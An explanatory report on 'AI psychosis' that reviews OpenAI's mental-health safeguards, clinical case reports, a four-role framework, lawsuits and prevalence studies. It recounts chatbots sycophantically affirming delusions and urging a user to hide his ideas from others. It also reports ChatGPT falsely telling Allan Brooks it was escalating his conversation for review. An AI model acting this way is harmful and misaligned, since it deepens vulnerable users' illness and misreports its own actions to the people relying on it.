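OpenAI has introduced some similar measures, though the ones closest to the team's escalation safeguards deal with suicide and violence. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are a limited version of a reflective check-in. OpenAI asks users in a pop-up whether this is a good time to stop, and one of the two buttons reads "Keep chatting".

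Three weeks later, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safety training can degrade over a long conversation. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and explore it with curiosity. OpenAI promised an update that would have ChatGPT explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

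By October 2025, OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader rated 92% of the new GPT-5's replies as meeting the company's standard, up from 27% for the August version, which cut the failure rate by almost 90%. Human experts, who compared the new model with GPT-4o, found only 39% fewer undesirable replies. The two comparisons used different older models, but the gap suggests that clinicians found more remaining problems than the grader detected. The experts also disagreed on roughly a quarter of the replies.

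One sample reply shows why they might disagree. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges the fear, states flatly that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise and suggests professional help. This is far better than agreeing, but it directly contradicts the user, which Morrin advised families to avoid. The reply also includes "Let's keep talking" and another question, when the user might be better off putting the phone down.

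OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes the closest match to an escalation safeguard. An adult can nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and trained staff review the case before any message goes out. The alert gives only the general reason, with no part of the chat. The design handles privacy with some care, but it would not help Nadia, because talking about number plates does not indicate a risk of self-harm. She could also remove her contact at any time.

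A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Along with new training, the summaries raised the rate of safe replies across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests and by 52% in tests involving harm to others. To follow a relapse plan, a chatbot would need much the same ability to connect a remark in one conversation with a request in a later one. OpenAI had so far used the summaries only for suicide, self-harm and violence. Its model writes them, whereas Morrin's team want the patient to write the relapse plan.

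The case of Allan Brooks shows what can happen without a working route to a human. ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in the transcripts, so software could detect at least some of the problem. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

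Morrin complained in August 2025 that OpenAI was consulting health professionals but appeared to have left out people with lived experience of severe mental illness. In announcements in October 2025 and May 2026, the company credited physicians, psychologists, researchers and suicide-prevention organisations, but mentioned no one who has had psychosis. People who have could tell designers whether a message they had written earlier would feel helpful or like another sign that someone was watching them. Morrin now works with the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, according to ISPS-US's *Hamilton Morrin*.

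Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of the four tools, although Morrin and colleagues called for urgent trials in the preprint. Morrin and his later co-authors have outlined experiments that could begin to provide evidence. Supervised volunteers would use chatbots with different levels of sycophancy or different ways of ending a conversation. Researchers would then measure how certain the volunteers felt, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how strongly they wanted to continue, and how they slept that night.

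## What later evidence says about cause, novelty and frequency

The preprint's subtitle says that everyday AIs "might be" fuelling psychosis, but The Independent's headline dropped the "might". On 20 August 2025, the BBC reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was troubled by a rise in reports of "AI psychosis". Such reports can rise because more people are falling ill or because more journalists are looking for cases.

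On the same day, Armitage (2025), in *AI psychosis*, advised other British GPs to recognise excessive chatbot use as a potential trigger for mental health crises. He cited the preprint and "multiple case reports". Despite the medical term, these reports were two news stories from Futurism, one of the outlets that had supplied Morrin's cases, so they were the same kind of evidence as the preprint's.

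When the *Guardian* covered the paper in March 2026, the paper's evidence about patients still consisted of 20 cases reported in the press. *The Lancet Psychiatry* had published it as a Personal View, a type of article in which authors argue for a position. Such an article can propose an explanation but cannot establish a cause. Even so, *Understanding “AI psychosis”*, a magazine feature published by the American Psychological Association in September 2026, presents psychologists as already responding to "AI-induced psychological harm".

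Research on patients came more slowly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, covers seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented users. But psychiatrists had begun to publish their own cases, which bear more directly on cause.

### Whether a chatbot can start a psychosis

Morrin's team have never claimed to have shown that chatbots can cause *de novo* psychosis, which is psychosis in someone with no earlier illness or known vulnerability. In their conference abstract, they write that current evidence points to reinforcement of delusions "rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia". That wording covers only schizophrenia, a lasting illness that doctors diagnose after at least a month of symptoms. A chatbot could in principle still set off a first, brief episode of delusions in someone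 who never develops schizophrenia.

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a more useful set of distinctions in *The Lancet Digital Health*, based on the role the chatbot plays. Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who specialises in psychosis, explains the four roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

- A *catalyst* triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
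- An *amplifier* worsens symptoms in someone who has such a history.
- A *coauthor* develops a story with the user that encourages risky action. Torous's example is the teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had gone along with his claim to be an assassin.
- An *object* is what the delusion is about, as when a patient believes that the chatbot is conscious or has supernatural powers.

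The same patient can fit more than one of these roles, because "catalyst" and "amplifier" depend on how ill the person was beforehand, while "coauthor" and "object" describe what happened in the conversation or what the person came to believe. Torous separates the roles by asking what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is developing schizophrenia and thinks a chatbot has special powers would probably develop the illness anyway. The chatbot is a true catalyst only if the person would otherwise have stayed well, which nobody can observe directly.

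*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from San Francisco. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and ADHD but had never had psychosis or mania. She took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for the ADHD. After going 36 hours short of sleep while on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she pressed it for more, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She spent another night without sleep in these conversations and was in a psychiatric hospital hours later.

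ChatGPT could be a catalyst here by Torous's definition, since she had no history of psychosis. But sleep loss and stimulants can each bring on psychosis, and she described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". She also spent the second of those nights talking to ChatGPT, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the sleep loss. It may have harmed her partly by keeping her awake, regardless of what it wrote.

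Ms A recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and relapsed three months later. Doctors suspect a drug more strongly if a reaction returns when they restart it, but Ms A's relapse cannot show whether ChatGPT mattered, because several other things had changed too. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, and she had again lost sleep, this time through air travel. She was also now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

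In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report, compares heavy chatbot use to the frequent showers that a patient with bipolar disorder takes when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

A Danish case that psychiatrists posted as a preprint in August 2026 is harder to explain this way. A man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He found the assessment uncannily accurate and began writing to ChatGPT much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could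 protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to hide his ideas from people who would not understand. He wandered around the parliament grounds for two days until the security service asked him to leave, and his family later took him to hospital.

The order of events fits the chatbot acting as a catalyst. He sent the diary about three months before his admission, and his family noticed a change about a month later. His relatives remembered him sleeping less at the start, but his smartwatch recorded roughly eight hours of sleep a night, so severe sleep loss is a less likely explanation than in Ms A's case. He recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and seven months after discharge he was well and working full-time.

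His psychiatrists agree with him that ChatGPT contributed to his illness, but say they cannot know what would have happened without it. Other causes are possible. He was under severe strain because a relative was dying and both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses. The final diagnosis was a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and bipolar disorder often begins at about his age in people who had seemed healthy. Seven months is too short to know whether he will have another episode. Among hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, a few will by coincidence have a first episode during a period of heavy use.

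This case is still the best evidence that a chatbot can be a catalyst, because the doctors examined the man and later read his full chat log. It makes the idea plausible, but a single case cannot settle it. Torous thinks chatbots very rarely act as catalysts. After reading the news, he had expected a wave of such patients at his clinic, but it never came.

Augustin and colleagues suggest that when a previously healthy person is affected, the process may be more like joining a cult or adopting a conspiracy theory than like schizophrenia. If so, the term "psychosis" may sometimes be wrong as well as premature, and some of these people may never go to a clinic like Torous's.

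### What the distinction means for the lawsuits

Several people suing OpenAI were already ill, or say so in their complaints. In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes what appears to be the same suit as reportedly the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026).

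He is making an amplifier claim, which is easier to prove than a catalyst claim. American negligence law generally allows people to recover damages when someone's carelessness makes an existing condition worse, even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. He has to show that ChatGPT made the episode worse than it would otherwise have been, but not that it gave him bipolar disorder. OpenAI can reply that mania often escalates by itself. A plaintiff with no psychiatric history would have to show that the illness would not have occurred at all without ChatGPT, which no published case has done.

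Another lawsuit, reported by Dupré (2026) in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, seems closer to the coauthor role. It alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. In such a case the chat log may matter more than the medical history, because it can show what the chatbot encouraged and when. If a chatbot was only the object of a delusion, there may be no legal claim, just as nobody could sensibly sue a television station because a patient thought the newsreader was addressing him.

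Some plaintiffs rely on other arguments. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. A court could decide whether that advice was unlawful before considering what made him ill, but damages would still depend on the cause. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and a settlement or verdict would not establish a medical mechanism.

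### Delusions about technology and delusions with it

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) argues that chatbots continue a familiar pattern in which patients believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them personal messages, and that the clinical problem is still finding meaning and intent where there is none. On this view, a patient who would have had a delusion about the radio in 1950 has one about ChatGPT today, and removing ChatGPT would change only what the delusion is about.

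Morrin and his co-authors accept this history but propose that people may now be moving from delusions about technology to delusions that they build with it. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not speaking to them, but a chatbot really does talk to its users.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Carlbring and Andersson call interactivity "a critical difference" and agree that it may alter the risk. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin describe their own proposal as a working hypothesis, and leave open whether chatbots introduce a new mechanism or strengthen an old one. They still disagree mostly about whether a large enough difference in degree counts as new.

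Between the radio and the chatbot came the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review from August 2026, discusses these algorithms. A social media feed reacts to the user and can be so accurate that it feels like surveillance. Some patients believed that their phones were reading their thoughts. But a feed mostly selects what other people have made, while a chatbot can write a new explanation of why this particular user is under surveillance. People have also long developed delusions together, in families and in sects. It seems to be new that one person can do this alone, at any hour, with a commercial product.

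Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have come closest to testing the distinction. They found 28 patients whose psychosis they linked to using a chatbot, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. If chatbots only supplied a topic for delusions, the two groups should be similar. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 61% of the chatbot users were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the others.

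That fits Morrin's idea, but age could also explain it. Young people are more likely both to be having a first episode and to use chatbots. Someone with a long illness may also have settled on a delusion years before ChatGPT existed. The comparison is between 17 patients and 8, which is too few to conclude much more.

### How often it happens

The Vanderbilt study, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Its 28 cases came from 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one in 7,700. According to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. A further 17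 patients with psychosis had used AI without any apparent effect.

The raters also applied the four roles, classing the chatbot as an amplifier in 64% of the cases and as the object in 21%, which leaves only four patients for catalyst and coauthor combined. Most patients were in a first episode, but such an episode usually develops over weeks or months before anyone treats it, so a chatbot can worsen symptoms that have already begun. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The 61% figure for first episodes suggests that a chatbot's replies may do most harm early in a psychosis, not that chatbots caused 61% of the illnesses.

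Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The investigators noted that this model was known to be sycophantic. But the period after the release was longer than the one before it, so about 16 cases would have come after the release if they had been spread evenly over time. ChatGPT also gained many users in those years, and doctors became more likely to ask about it and record the answer. The timing is consistent with harm from GPT-4o but is weak evidence for it.

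As Petrova (2026) describes in *AI and mental health*, Østergaard's group had already searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who used the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found mentions in the records of 126 patients. In 38 cases they found signs of possible harm. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these, and others involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, mania or compulsive use. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

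Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. He is probably right that they missed some. But a note linking a chatbot to a patient's decline does not show that the chatbot caused it, so some of the 38 may not belong in the count.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations instead of patients. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The worst distortions of belief included Claude emphatically confirming persecution stories or grandiose identities. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which suggests that user ratings are a poor way to detect the problem.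 The study measured only potential, because the researchers could read the conversations but could not see what users went on to believe or do.

The largest number comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets this beside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. The multiplication is simple:

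800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same total. It is alarming, but even an accurate count would include people whom ChatGPT had harmed, people it had helped and people it had not affected. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than two and a half million of them would have it, whatever the chatbot did. Many would show no signs in a given week, and OpenAI's software would miss some who did and wrongly flag others who were well. The company warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

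| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt study | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients, over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Danish study | Patients with any possible harm from a chatbot | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, over almost three years | 0.07% |
| Danish study | Patients whose delusions had worsened | The same patients | 0.02% |
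| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe disempowerment potential | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's users in one week | 0.07% |

The Danish and OpenAI figures are both 0.07% by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes mentioned possible harm of any kind over nearly three years. OpenAI's is the share of all users, most of them presumably not psychiatric patients, who showed possible symptoms from any cause in a single week.

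The unit makes a large difference even within one company's data. OpenAI's 0.07% of users corresponds to only 0.01% of messages. Sharma's figure cannot be converted into a number of people, since one person in a crisis might account for dozens of the severe conversations, while another might have only one among hundreds. The two hospital rates depend on which patients they are divided by. Most people who receive mental health care do not have psychosis, so the Vanderbilt rate would be far higher if the team had divided by patients with psychosis. Dividing by patients who used chatbots would give a different rate again, but no hospital appears to have recorded how many did.

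It is just as hard to tell whether the problem is growing. "Delusions by design?" predicted that the number of cases was "only set to rise" (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common over time in the conversations they studied, and the Vanderbilt team began their search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. But if chatbot use keeps growing, the number of cases could rise even if each user's risk falls.
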